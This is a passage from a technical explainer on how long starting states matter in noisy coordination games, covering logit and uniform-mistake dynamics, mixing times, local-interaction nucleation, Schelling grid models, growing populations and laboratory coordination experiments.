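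How risk-seeking players must be depends on the type of noise. The cutoff for this game, from Mohammadi and colleagues' equations, is β ≈ 0.28 under uniform mistakes and β ≈ 0.42 under logit noise. Uniform mistakes favour the action that is better against an even split, while logit noise favours the action whose advantage is greater on average over all possible splits. At β = 0.35, when players value a coin toss between 0 and 4 at about 2.65, a large population ends up at all-1 with uniform mistakes and at all-2 with logit noise.

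Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the better worst case, or is better on one and tied on the other, both kinds of noise select it at every β if the population is large enough. All-A in the ten-player game meets this condition because its payoff is 3 rather than 2, and the two actions tie with a worst case of 0.

These results assume that everyone in a population has the same attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) studies a population of two groups with different attitudes, so the share of A-players above which A is the best response differs between the groups. If the group with the lower threshold plays A and the other plays B, the share of A-players can lie between the two thresholds. Nobody then wants to switch, and this polarised state is a candidate for the long-run outcome,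 along with all-A and all-B.

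## How long does the starting state go on mattering under noise?

Under logit noise the starting state eventually stops mattering, but this can take seven steps in one case and longer than any population will exist in another. The time depends on the noise level, the number of players and who interacts with whom.

### Mixing time and metastability

Mathematicians measure how long the starting state matters by the mixing time, which is the number of steps needed to bring the distribution over states within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting state. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The limit of 1/4 is a convention, and a stricter limit ε lengthens the mixing time by a factor of at most order log(1/ε).

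In the road game, the distance t steps after starting at LL is half of (1 − e)ᵗ, where e is again the probability that a driver accepts a loss of 1. The mixing time is therefore 7 steps at T ≈ 0.455, 104 steps at T = 0.2 and about 15,300 steps at T = 0.1.

A slow process can look settled long before it has mixed. At T = 0.1, drivers who start at LL have a 98% chance of being there after 1,000 steps, although the long-run probability is only 50%. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* calls a distribution metastable if a process that starts from it stays within a small distance of it for a long time, though not necessarily forever. The distribution that puts all probability on LL is metastable in this sense, as is the one that puts it all on RR. For the first few thousand steps, an observer needs to know which side the drivers started on to predict where they are.

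### Escaping from all-B

In the ten-player game, low noise selects all-A, so the starting state matters most for a population that begins at all-B. From here on, each player's payoff is the average over her opponents instead of the total, which keeps payoffs on the same scale as the population grows. Averaging divides the ten-player payoffs by nine, so a noise level of 5 in the earlier version corresponds to 0.56 here.

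The barrier out of all-B, which was 42 in total payoffs, is now 42/9, or about 4.7. At low noise the time to escape grows like exp(4.7/T). The table compares this rule with the exact average number of steps from all-B to all-A, which follows from the probabilities of gaining or losing one A-player at each step:

| Noise level T | exp(42/9T) | Exact average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 110 |
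| 0.5 | 11,300 | 1,010 |
| 0.25 | 128 million | 4.9 million |

The rule gives the right order of growth but overstates the time by a factor that approaches 50 as T goes to 0. It counts only one escape path, but the population can escape through any of the 210 states with exactly four A-players. The close match at T = 1 is a coincidence.

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* proves that the exponential rule holds for the mixing time of every potential game with a positive barrier. For any two states, take the barrier on the way from the one with lower potential (or from either, if they are level) to the other. Let ζ be the largest such barrier. At low noise, the mixing time is exp(ζ/T), up to factors that grow more slowly than any exponential in 1/T. In the ten-player game, ζ is 42/9. The barrier out of all-A is higher, at 87/9, but it doesn't delay mixing because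 in the long run the population is nearly always at all-A.

At very high noise, mixing takes on the order of n log n steps for n players, or about log n revisions per player. The proof requires T to exceed n times the largest change in potential that one player can cause, which is far more noise than necessary. In the ten-player game, the proof would apply only for T above 30.

Mixing can also stay fast as the noise vanishes. If every player has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other whatever the rest do, the mixing time has an upper limit that doesn't depend on T, although this limit can be exponential in the number of players. Auletta and colleagues found the same independence from T in a three-player game with two equilibria. The players choose between two sets of shared facilities, and each pays more the more users her facilities have. Everyone pays 2 in the good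 equilibrium and 5 in the bad one. But the bad equilibrium isn't strict. When both others choose the bad set, a player pays the same for either set, so play can leave the bad equilibrium without crossing a barrier.

### When the pattern settles before the map

Different features of the starting state can stop mattering at very different times. In the city with two blocks at m = 0.5, the barrier from the mixed pattern to segregation is 0.125. At T = 0.1, a mixed city segregates after 126 steps on average, or about eight offers per household.

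But in a segregated city, either the first or the second block is red. To swap the two, the city must first return to an even mix, which means crossing a barrier of 2.125. From a segregated start this takes about 11 million steps on average, or 750,000 offers per household. After 10,000 steps, we can predict that the city is segregated without the starting map, but we need the map to predict which block is red. Comparing average segregation from two starts, as Grauwin and colleagues did to decide when to stop their logit runs, can therefore show agreement long before the process has mixed.

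### Large populations

If everyone plays everyone, the barrier grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. With the ten-player payoffs it is 4.7 for 10 players, 8.6 for 20 and 40.6 for 100, or about 0.4 per player.

At T = 0.5, the exponential rule gives an escape time of about 10³⁵ steps for 100 players. The exact average is about 18 billion steps, or 180 million revisions per player, compared with about 100 revisions per player when there are ten players. The rule overestimates the time because it applies when T goes to 0 with the number of players fixed. When the population grows at a fixed T, the number of states near the top of the barrier also grows exponentially, which makes the top much easier to reach. The escape time still grows exponentially with the population, but each extra player adds only about 17% to the revisions per player.

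In an infinite population, the share x of A-players follows Blume and Durlauf's differential equation. If utility is the share of others who match a player's own action, its fixed points solve the same equation as quantal response equilibrium in the road game:

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/T)).

An even split, x = 1/2, is always a solution. The slope of the right side there is 1/(2T), and it is less steep everywhere else. If T is at least 1/2, the slope is never above 1, so the even split is the only solution. If T is below 1/2, there are two more, one on each side:

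| Noise level T | Solutions for the share playing A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.24, 0.50, 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.95 |

When the noise level is below 1/2, the starting state matters forever in an infinite population, because the population approaches the outer solution on the side where it began and stays there. A large finite population eventually moves to the other outer solution, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of players.

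Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, also places the boundary for this game at T = 1/2, whereas standard arguments guaranteed a single solution only for T above 1. The theorem covers games with any number of actions, provided that payoffs are linear in the population shares. If T exceeds half of the largest factor by which the game turns a change in shares into a change in payoffs, there is a single solution and the population converges to it from every start. In the matching game, the distance to the solution shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(1 − 1/(2T))t), where one unit of time gives each player one revision on average. The distance halves within 1.4 revisions per player at T = 1, but halving may take up to 7.6 at T = 0.55, close to the boundary.

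When one action is better than the other, less noise is enough to remove the dependence on the starting state. With the ten-player payoffs, the equation becomes x = 1/(1 + exp(−(5x − 2)/T)). Wang's condition guarantees a single solution for T above 1.25, but solving the equation shows that the solutions near all-B disappear once T is above about 0.73. At T = 0.5, a very large population that starts at all-B stays at about 2% A-players. At T = 1, a population with the same start reaches 80% A-players after about eight revisions per player, however large it is.

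Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young pointed out in 2013 that predictions from vanishing noise are often irrelevant for large populations because escape takes too long, but that with substantial noise the expected wait can stay bounded as the population grows, even if everyone plays everyone. The prediction is then less exact. At T = 1, the population settles at about 94% A-players rather than 100%.

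*Airdrop Games* (2025) applies the same tools to airdrops, in which a project gives digital tokens to early users. It gives tight bounds on mixing times for players who decide whether to contribute to a project that succeeds only if enough of them do. In its simulations, contributions take longer to first reach the threshold when the cost of contributing is higher, and larger rewards help keep them above it.

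### Local interaction

Escape can be fast at low noise if players interact only with a few neighbours. Ellison showed this in 1993 by comparing a population in which everyone plays everyone with a circle in which each player plays only those within a fixed distance. His players made uniform mistakes. He concluded that historical accidents determine the outcome under global interaction, while selection can take effect within a reasonable time under local interaction.

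The barriers show why. With the ten-player payoffs, averaged over each player's opponents, the barriers out of all-B are:

| Who plays whom | Barrier out of all-B |
|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone, 10 players | 4.7 |
| Everyone plays everyone, 100 players | 40.6 |
| Ring, two neighbours each, any size | 2 |
| Large square lattice, four neighbours each | 4 |

On the ring, a single mistaken switch to A from all-B lowers the player's payoff by 2, and each neighbour then gains by switching too. At T = 0.25, a player at all-B makes this mistake about once in 3,000 revisions. In a ring of 100 players, somebody therefore makes it about every 30 revisions per player, and more often than not a neighbour switches to A before that player switches back. If everyone played everyone, the same population would need more than 10⁴⁰ revisions per player to escape all-B. A larger ring doesn't raise the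 barrier, and it has more players who could make the first mistake.

On the lattice, a finite cluster of A-players can't convert everyone by best response alone, but with noise it can. If the cluster is a rectangle and losses are measured in total payoffs, adding a row requires one B-player beside an edge to switch to A at a loss of 3. Her neighbours along the edge then gain by switching, so the row fills up. Removing a row of L players requires L − 1 of them to switch to B at a loss of 2 each, after which the last one gains by switching.

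A row of two is therefore easier to remove than to add, since removing it means a payoff loss of 2 and adding it a loss of 3. For a row of three, the loss is 4 for removal and still 3 for addition, so clusters at least three players wide tend to grow. The path from all-B with the smallest loss reaches its lowest potential at seven A-players, where the loss is 16 in total payoffs, or 4 when averaged. This loss doesn't depend on the size of the population.

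Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, note that physicists call this mechanism nucleation. Their main theorem applies to any network and considers the orders in which players could switch, one at a time, to the risk-dominant action. Each stage has a score, which is the number of links between players who have switched and players who haven't, minus a term for the new action's advantage. The highest score in an order measures how hard that order is, and the best order is the one whose highest score is lowest. At low noise, the logarithm of the time to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium is proportional to the best order's highest score, calculated for the part of the network where it is greatest. That part may be a small, tightly knit group that keeps playing the old action after everyone else has switched.

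For large networks of n players, the result separates four cases:

- If players have positions in a space of fixed dimension and link only to others within a fixed distance, the peak stays bounded as n grows.
- If every player also has a few random long-distance links, but these become rare quickly enough with distance, the peak grows at least as fast as log n / log log n. The risk-dominant action spreads through most of the network, but small, highly connected regions delay the last stages.
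- If long-distance links are more common than that, the peak grows in proportion to n, provided that the advantage of the new action is small enough.
- If each player has k neighbours chosen at random, the peak also grows in proportion to n, again unless the new action has a large advantage.

In the last case, the condition holds for the ten-player payoffs whenever k is at least three. A player with three neighbours on a random network has fewer neighbours than a player on the square lattice, yet escape takes exponentially long on the random network, so having few neighbours is not what makes escape fast. A large cluster on the lattice has few links to the outside for its size, whereas on the random network every group that contains a sizeable part of the population, but no more than half, has many links to the rest. These links put the group's members under pressure to switch back, and no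 small cluster is protected from this pressure.

### When neither action has an advantage

Nucleation depends on one action being risk dominant. If both actions have the same payoff, a large cluster does not tend to grow, and the shape of the network matters even more.

Mixing is still fast on a ring where each player's utility is the share of her two neighbours who match her. One player must accept a loss of 1 to start a new cluster, but the cluster can then grow without further losses, because a player at the border between two clusters is indifferent. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* proves that the mixing time is at least of order exp(1/T) and at most of order n log n · exp(1/T). For 100 players at T = 0.25, the proof gives an upper limit of about 16,700 steps, or 167 revisions per player. If the same 100 players all played each other, the mixing time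 would contain a factor of about 10¹⁴.

*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* shows that if d of the n players on a ring start with A and the noise is low enough, then before mixing the population reaches all-A with a probability close to d/n and otherwise reaches all-B. If 30 of 100 players start with A, the chance of reaching all-A is about 30%. Borders between clusters are equally likely to move in either direction. A lone A-player switches to B whenever she revises, while each of her two neighbours switches to A half the time when revising, so the number of A-players is still as likely to rise as to fall. The expected number of A-players therefore stays constant until one action takes over. This happens within n⁵ steps with high probability, and the population then stays there for a time of order exp(1/T).

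When everyone plays everyone and the actions have equal payoffs, the starting majority usually decides the outcome instead. The same paper proves that, at low enough noise, an initial lead of order √n is enough. The population then reaches unanimity on the majority's action within n⁴ steps and stays close to it for much longer. Random initial choices typically produce a lead of this order.

A square lattice lies between these extremes. For one action to replace the other, a border between them must form and cross the whole lattice, and at some point it is about as long as one side. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* shows that the mixing time is at most exponential in the network's cutwidth divided by T. The cutwidth is found by placing the players in a line and taking the largest number of links that cross any gap between successive players. This number depends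 on the arrangement, and the cutwidth is its smallest possible value. It is 2 for a ring, about n²/4 when everyone is linked to everyone, and about the length of a side for a square lattice, which matches the length of the border.

### Schelling's model on a grid

Red and green households are interchangeable in most versions of Schelling's model, so the model belongs with the games in which neither side has an advantage. Bhakta, Miracle and Randall proved in *Clustering and Mixing Times for Segregation Models on Z2* that mixing on an n-by-n grid can be fast or slow depending on the strength of preferences.

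The model's city is open, so households can move in from outside or leave. At each step, the process picks one home and proposes that it become red, blue or vacant. The long-run probability of a map is proportional to λ raised to the total happiness of all residents, so λ corresponds to e^(1/T). When λ is close to 1, preferences have little influence on who moves.

If λ is low enough, the mixing time is polynomial in n for every happiness function in the model, and the city is integrated. If λ is high enough, the mixing time is exponential in n, and one colour dominates the city. The second result covers households that become happier with every neighbour of their own colour, and households that are content once the share of like neighbours reaches a threshold of at least one half, as in Schelling's original rule.

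Bhakta and colleagues prove that mixing is slow by finding a bottleneck. To change from mostly red to mostly blue, the city must pass through maps in which a border between the colours runs all the way from one side to the other. By matching each of these maps with much more likely ones, they show that the bottleneck maps together have an exponentially small long-run probability. A city that starts red therefore stays mostly red for an exponentially long time, although red and blue are equally likely in the long run.

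These results don't apply directly to the logit cities of Grauwin and colleagues. Bhakta and colleagues use moves that depend on everyone's happiness, not only the mover's, and in their open cities the number of households in each group can change. They report only initial results for closed cities, where segregation means large clusters of both colours. But mixing is slow in their model because a long border carries a larger penalty than a short one, and that is likely to matter in the logit cities too.

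### Growing populations

The result that the long-run distribution is unique assumes a fixed number of players. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, let the population grow and found that the starting state can then matter forever. In their main model, every player revises in every period and makes a uniform mistake with probability ε. Newcomers choose a best response when they enter.

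As the population grows, it becomes less likely that enough players make mistakes at the same time to leave an equilibrium. The chance of leaving in a given period is about ρ^N, where N is the current number of players and ρ is a number below 1 that depends on the game and on ε. The long-run outcome depends on whether the sum of these chances over all periods is finite. If it is, the population leaves the equilibrium only finitely many times. If N grows like c ln t, where t is the number of periods, then ρ^N is a power of t, and the sum is finite when c is large enough.

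With the ten-player payoffs and ε = 0.01, there are three possibilities:

| Growth of the population | What happens |
|---|---|
| Without limit, but slower than 0.48 ln t | Switches between equilibria forever, but the chance of finding it at all-A approaches 1 (if growth is steady) |
| Between 0.48 ln t and 0.85 ln t | Settles at all-A for good |
| Faster than 0.85 ln t | Settles for good, and either equilibrium is possible |

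A population at the upper boundary would have about 12 members after a million periods and 24 after a trillion. Almost any realistic population would grow faster. If growth is at least logarithmic, the probability that the population never leaves the basin where it started approaches 1 as ε goes to 0.

The result also holds if players revise only occasionally, although the growth rate must then be a sufficiently large multiple of ln t. With a growing population, the starting state never stops mattering. This differs from the complaint that escape takes too long, which applies to a fixed population, where the starting state does stop mattering after a very long time. For a fixed population over a limited period, Sandholm and Pauzner find that the population size needed to make history decisive grows only with the logarithm of the period's length.

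Local interaction may be an exception. If newcomers join a ring and everyone keeps the same number of neighbours, growth doesn't raise the number of mistakes needed to start a successful cluster. Sandholm and Pauzner therefore think the population would probably still end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, but don't prove it.

### Falling noise

A similar calculation shows how quickly noise can fade before the starting state matters permanently. Suppose ten players all revise in every period, again under Sandholm and Pauzner's rules. Leaving all-B takes four simultaneous mistakes, and leaving all-A takes seven. If the mistake rate falls like t^(−1/4), the chance of leaving all-B in period t falls like 1/t, and these chances have an infinite sum. If the rate falls like a higher power of 1/t, the sum is finite, and the population can remain at all-B forever. If the rate falls more slowly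 than t^(−1/4) but faster than t^(−1/7), the population is certain to leave all-B and eventually stays at all-A. If it falls more slowly than t^(−1/7), the population keeps leaving both equilibria, but the chance that it is at all-A approaches 1.

The same reasoning gives an approximate limit on how fast T can fall under the logit rule. If T falls like c/ln t, with one player revising at a time and averaged payoffs, the chance of escaping from all-B at step t is of order exp(−4.7/T), which equals t^(−4.7/c). The sum of these chances is infinite only if c is at least 4.7. At c = 4.7, T is still 0.34 after a million steps and 0.17 after a trillion. If T falls faster than this, some populations that start at all-B never leave it.

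## Do groups in experiments stay where they began, and do their errors look like logit noise?

Some groups in laboratory coordination games keep the outcome of their first round, while others soon leave it. Whether a group stays depends in large part on how many people have to deviate at once and how much they lose by deviating.

### The median game

The best-known evidence of lock-in comes from the median game that van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) ran for *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*. Groups of nine chose efforts from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, and learned the group's median effort after each round. In the main version, a player who chose effort x when the median was M earned, in dollars,

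0.6 + 0.1M − 0.05(M − x)².

The best response is to match the median, so the game has seven strict equilibria, one for each effort level. Each player earns $1.30 a round if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. Only 15% of players chose 7 in the first round, and all six groups settled on an effort below 7.

Crawford (1997) reports in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that groups in this version and two variants "invariably" converged to the equilibrium determined by their first median, which differed between groups. In *When and Why?*, a survey of coordination failure in the laboratory, Devetag and Ortmann cite two other teams that found the same result with the same payoffs.

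Ten rounds of lock-in don't rule out noise, however, because a noisy group would look locked in too. If everyone chooses 4, a single player who moves up to 5 loses 5 cents and leaves the median unchanged. Five of the nine players would have to move up in the same round to raise it. If each player deviated independently in 5% of rounds, five or more would deviate together only about once in 30,000 rounds.

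The groups also chose their own starting states. A group's caution may lead it to choose low efforts in both the first and last rounds, so the match between the two medians doesn't prove that the first caused the second.

A later experiment by the same team changed how groups began. In each round, 18 people bid for the right to be one of nine players in the median game. All eight groups bid the price up to a level that players could recover only at all-7, and they reached all-7 within three to five rounds. An auction selects the most optimistic people, but Crawford argues that this alone can't explain such a large improvement. Players could also infer from the price how much the others expected to earn, so the auction changed more than the first median.

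### When a good start doesn't last

In the same team's minimum game of 1990, payoffs depended on the group's lowest effort instead of its median. Each player in a group of 14 to 16 earned 0.6 + 0.2N − 0.1x, where N is the minimum and x is the player's own effort. Every common effort is again a strict equilibrium. One player can lower the minimum alone, but raising it from a common effort requires everyone to choose a higher effort. In the experiment, choices fell toward 1.

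In four of the six sessions, the experimenters temporarily removed the cost of effort, and groups quickly reached the efficient outcome. When the cost returned, efforts fell as they had before, so the good starting point made almost no difference.

Crawford explains both results with one model. A player's effort in round t is

x(t) = α + β·y(t − 1) + (1 − β)·x(t − 1) + shock,

where y is the group's median or minimum, β is the weight on that latest observation, and α is a trend that dies out. With β = 1 and no trend, this is best response plus noise. Shocks pull the minimum down because it follows the most pessimistic player. Among 15 players with normally distributed shocks, the lowest is on average about 1.7 standard deviations below the mean. The median has no such bias.

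Crawford's estimates suggest that the shocks were large at first and shrank steadily to zero as players learned to predict each other. Each group then settled on one equilibrium and stayed there, as expected in theory when noise fades quickly enough. In this model, the final equilibrium depends on the early shocks as well as the first choices.

Lock-in also weakens when players can move in smaller steps. Devetag and Ortmann describe an experiment with 101 possible efforts and twice as many rounds, in which groups tended to move toward the efficient outcome. Under the median game's payoffs, a step one tenth as large would reduce a player's payoff by one hundredth as much, so a player could try a slightly higher effort and lose almost nothing.

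Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested a game whose starting states fall into basins on either side of a threshold. They took the threshold from fictitious play, a rule under which players respond to the average of past choices, not just the latest ones. As predicted, small differences in groups' starting states led to different equilibria, some of them inefficient. This game is a closer test of the theoretical claim than the median game, because it tests where the outcome should change as well as whether it persists. However, Devetag and Ortmann note some drift toward efficiency here too, perhaps because the game had many possible actions and more rounds.

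### Twenty people on a ring

Mäs and Helbing (2020), in *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, tested whether rare errors can move a group out of a strict equilibrium. They arranged groups of 20 people on a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. In each of 150 rounds, everyone chose red or blue at the same time. A player earned 1 unit for each neighbour who chose the same colour, plus P units for choosing her favourite colour. Favourites alternated around the ring.

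If everyone chooses her favourite colour, two of each player's four neighbours choose the same colour as she does. She earns P + 2 and would earn 2 by switching, so this mixed state is a strict equilibrium. Everyone choosing the same colour is also a strict equilibrium for the values of P in the experiment. In the first round, 78% of players chose their favourite colour.

At P = 1, all three groups soon left the mixed pattern and agreed on one colour, which they kept until the end. At P = 3, all three groups stayed mixed throughout. Best response without noise predicts the mixed state in both cases. The logit rule predicted both outcomes correctly, with a noise level of about 0.67 that Mäs and Helbing estimated from the players' choices. At that level, the chance of a deviation varies greatly between states:

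| State | Loss from deviating | Chance of deviating under logit |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, P = 1 | 1 | 18% |
| Mixed, P = 3 | 3 | 1.1% |
| One colour, P = 1, player who prefers the other colour | 3 | 1.1% |
| One colour, P = 1, player who prefers this colour | 5 | 0.06% |

At P = 1, two deviations in the same round can convert the ring. Suppose two players who prefer blue and sit two places apart both switch to red. Each now has three red neighbours, so each earns 3 from red and would earn 2 from blue. The next blue players on either side face the same choice and switch too, and red spreads around the ring. At P = 3, each of the first two players would earn 4 from blue, so they switch back.

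Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, analysed individual decisions from these groups and from seven others on a different network. They found that 96% of choices were best responses and that errors were rarer when they reduced the player's payoff more, which supports logit noise over uniform mistakes. But some people deviated more than others, and deviation rates also varied with players' recent payoffs in a way that suggests trial and error. Neither model includes these features. Mäs and Nax found little evidence that errors clustered in time or among neighbours.

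The 96% figure partly reflects the experiment's design. Players knew their neighbours' last choices but not their neighbours' payoffs or the shape of the network, so they had little information on which to base any strategy other than best response. Once a group has settled, repeating the previous choice is also a best response, so we can't distinguish best response from habit in long periods without change.

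Both rules fail on the second network. Each player's four neighbours had the opposite favourite, so if everyone began with her favourite, nobody matched a neighbour. Best response then makes everyone switch in every round, forever. At P = 1, the logit rule also predicts that this cycle will last for the whole experiment, but all three groups quickly agreed on one colour. At P = 3, the four groups agreed sooner than the logit rule predicted, though one group's agreement later broke down. Mäs and Helbing had expected this, because people who see their neighbours alternate stop assuming that those neighbours will repeat their last choice. The logit rule adds random errors to best response but keeps that assumption.

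### Two camps that want different conventions

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found less support for logit noise. They had 12 groups of 20 people play for 200 rounds, with each person matched against everyone else in their group. Each group had two camps, one preferring action a and the other b. The experiment used three games, each with three strict equilibria: all-a, all-b and a split in which each camp plays its preferred action.

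In game 1, the camps had 11 and 9 members. Payoffs at the three equilibria were:

| Equilibrium | Camp that prefers a | Camp that prefers b |
|---|---|---|
| All-a | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Split | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| All-b | 0.43 | 0.67 |

All four groups in game 1 began near the split equilibrium. Under best response without noise they would have stayed there, but they eventually settled at all-b. Across the three games, groups moved from one basin to another between 5 and 27 times.

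Many of these moves needed few simultaneous deviations. Two or three are enough to leave the split equilibrium in game 1, and one is enough in game 3, whereas leaving all-b in game 1 takes nine. The starting state therefore did not fix the outcome in a game where the groups' first equilibrium was easy to leave, but groups could still get locked in at equilibria that are harder to leave.

Lim and Neary also give the equilibrium that each type of noise would select in the long run. Errors are "directed" when people make them only toward their own camp's favourite.

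| Game | Uniform | Logit | Directed | Where groups settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all-b | all-b | all-b | all-b |
| 2 | all-a | all-a | all-b | all-a |
| 3 | all-a | all-b | all-b | all-a |

The uniform-mistake model predicts all three outcomes, but this is weak evidence for it. In game 3, moving from the split equilibrium to all-a takes one deviation, while moving to all-b takes seven. Groups that passed through the split equilibrium could therefore easily have reached all-a first and stayed there for the rest of the session, whatever the long-run distribution. Two hundred rounds are too few to distinguish this from convergence to the long-run distribution when predicted waiting times can run to millions of rounds.

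About 92% of individual choices were best responses, and the share of errors fell over the session. When the best response was a player's own favourite, between 1% and 9% of choices were errors, depending on the game and the camp. The error rate rose to between 13% and 35%, with one exception at 79%, when the best response was the other camp's favourite.

Lim and Neary interpret this difference as evidence of directed errors, but logit noise predicts a difference in the same direction. At all-a in game 1, deviating lowers a player's payoff by 0.57 in the camp that prefers a and by only 0.33 in the other camp, so the other camp should make more errors.

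To separate the explanations, Lim and Neary estimated how errors depended on the payoffs from the best response and the alternative. Under logit, errors should become rarer as the first payoff rises and more common as the second rises. They found only the first effect in the pooled data, and no single session clearly showed both.

This test has a weakness. For people in the same camp with the same best response, the number of others playing a determines both payoffs, and whenever one rises the other falls. Distinguishing the two effects therefore requires comparing people in different camps or with different best responses. The result counts against the simple logit rule, but it doesn't show that people ignore how much payoff they lose by making an error.

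Errors persist, which is a clearer problem for both logit and uniform noise. Players who had just deviated did so again about half the time, compared with 3% to 4% after a best response. The logit derivation assumes that a player's unobserved motives are drawn afresh at each decision, but these motives seem to last. In exit surveys, some players said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current outcome.

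Differences in design may explain why Mäs and Nax found so little clustering. Lim and Neary's players knew everyone's payoffs and saw how many people had chosen each action, so they had more reason to try to lead the group to another state. The games also tested the effect of cost differently. Lim and Neary point out that their players faced 80 payoff levels, compared with only six in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments.

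### Costs, experience and context

Other experiments support the idea that the size of payoff differences matters, even when the best responses stay the same. Devetag and Ortmann describe three stag hunts that differed in how much a player gained by choosing the better action. Behaviour converged faster when the gain was larger, which uniform mistakes would not explain.

In 2005, Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort in small minimum and median games with changing partners. The set of equilibria stayed the same, but people coordinated on the efficient outcome more often when effort cost less. A noise level estimated from the two-person games helped to predict behaviour in groups of three, which is a stricter test than fitting a new noise level to each game.

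However, people don't always follow the best-response part of the model. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared stag hunts on tightly clustered and random networks. Simulations had predicted more efficient outcomes on the clustered network, but human players did no better there. The simulations matched the experiment once they used the players' actual rule, which wasn't pure best response to the last round.

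In *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* (Frey, Corten and Buskens, 2012), experienced players coordinated on the equilibrium with the higher payoff even though the other was risk dominant. Inexperienced players reached an equilibrium by adapting to each other, and the shape of the network did not affect how often they reached the higher-payoff one. Their reactions to deviations cast doubt on the prediction that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

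A person's noise level may vary between games, so a value of T estimated in one set of games may be wrong for the same people in another. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games from either a narrow or a wide range. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow, which fits a model in which they use limited attention efficiently. Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variation in behaviour to cognitive noise.

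Neither ring experiment nor any of Lim and Neary's three games allowed ties between actions, so they don't show how often people make neutral moves. In Schelling's model, such moves can determine whether the starting state matters.
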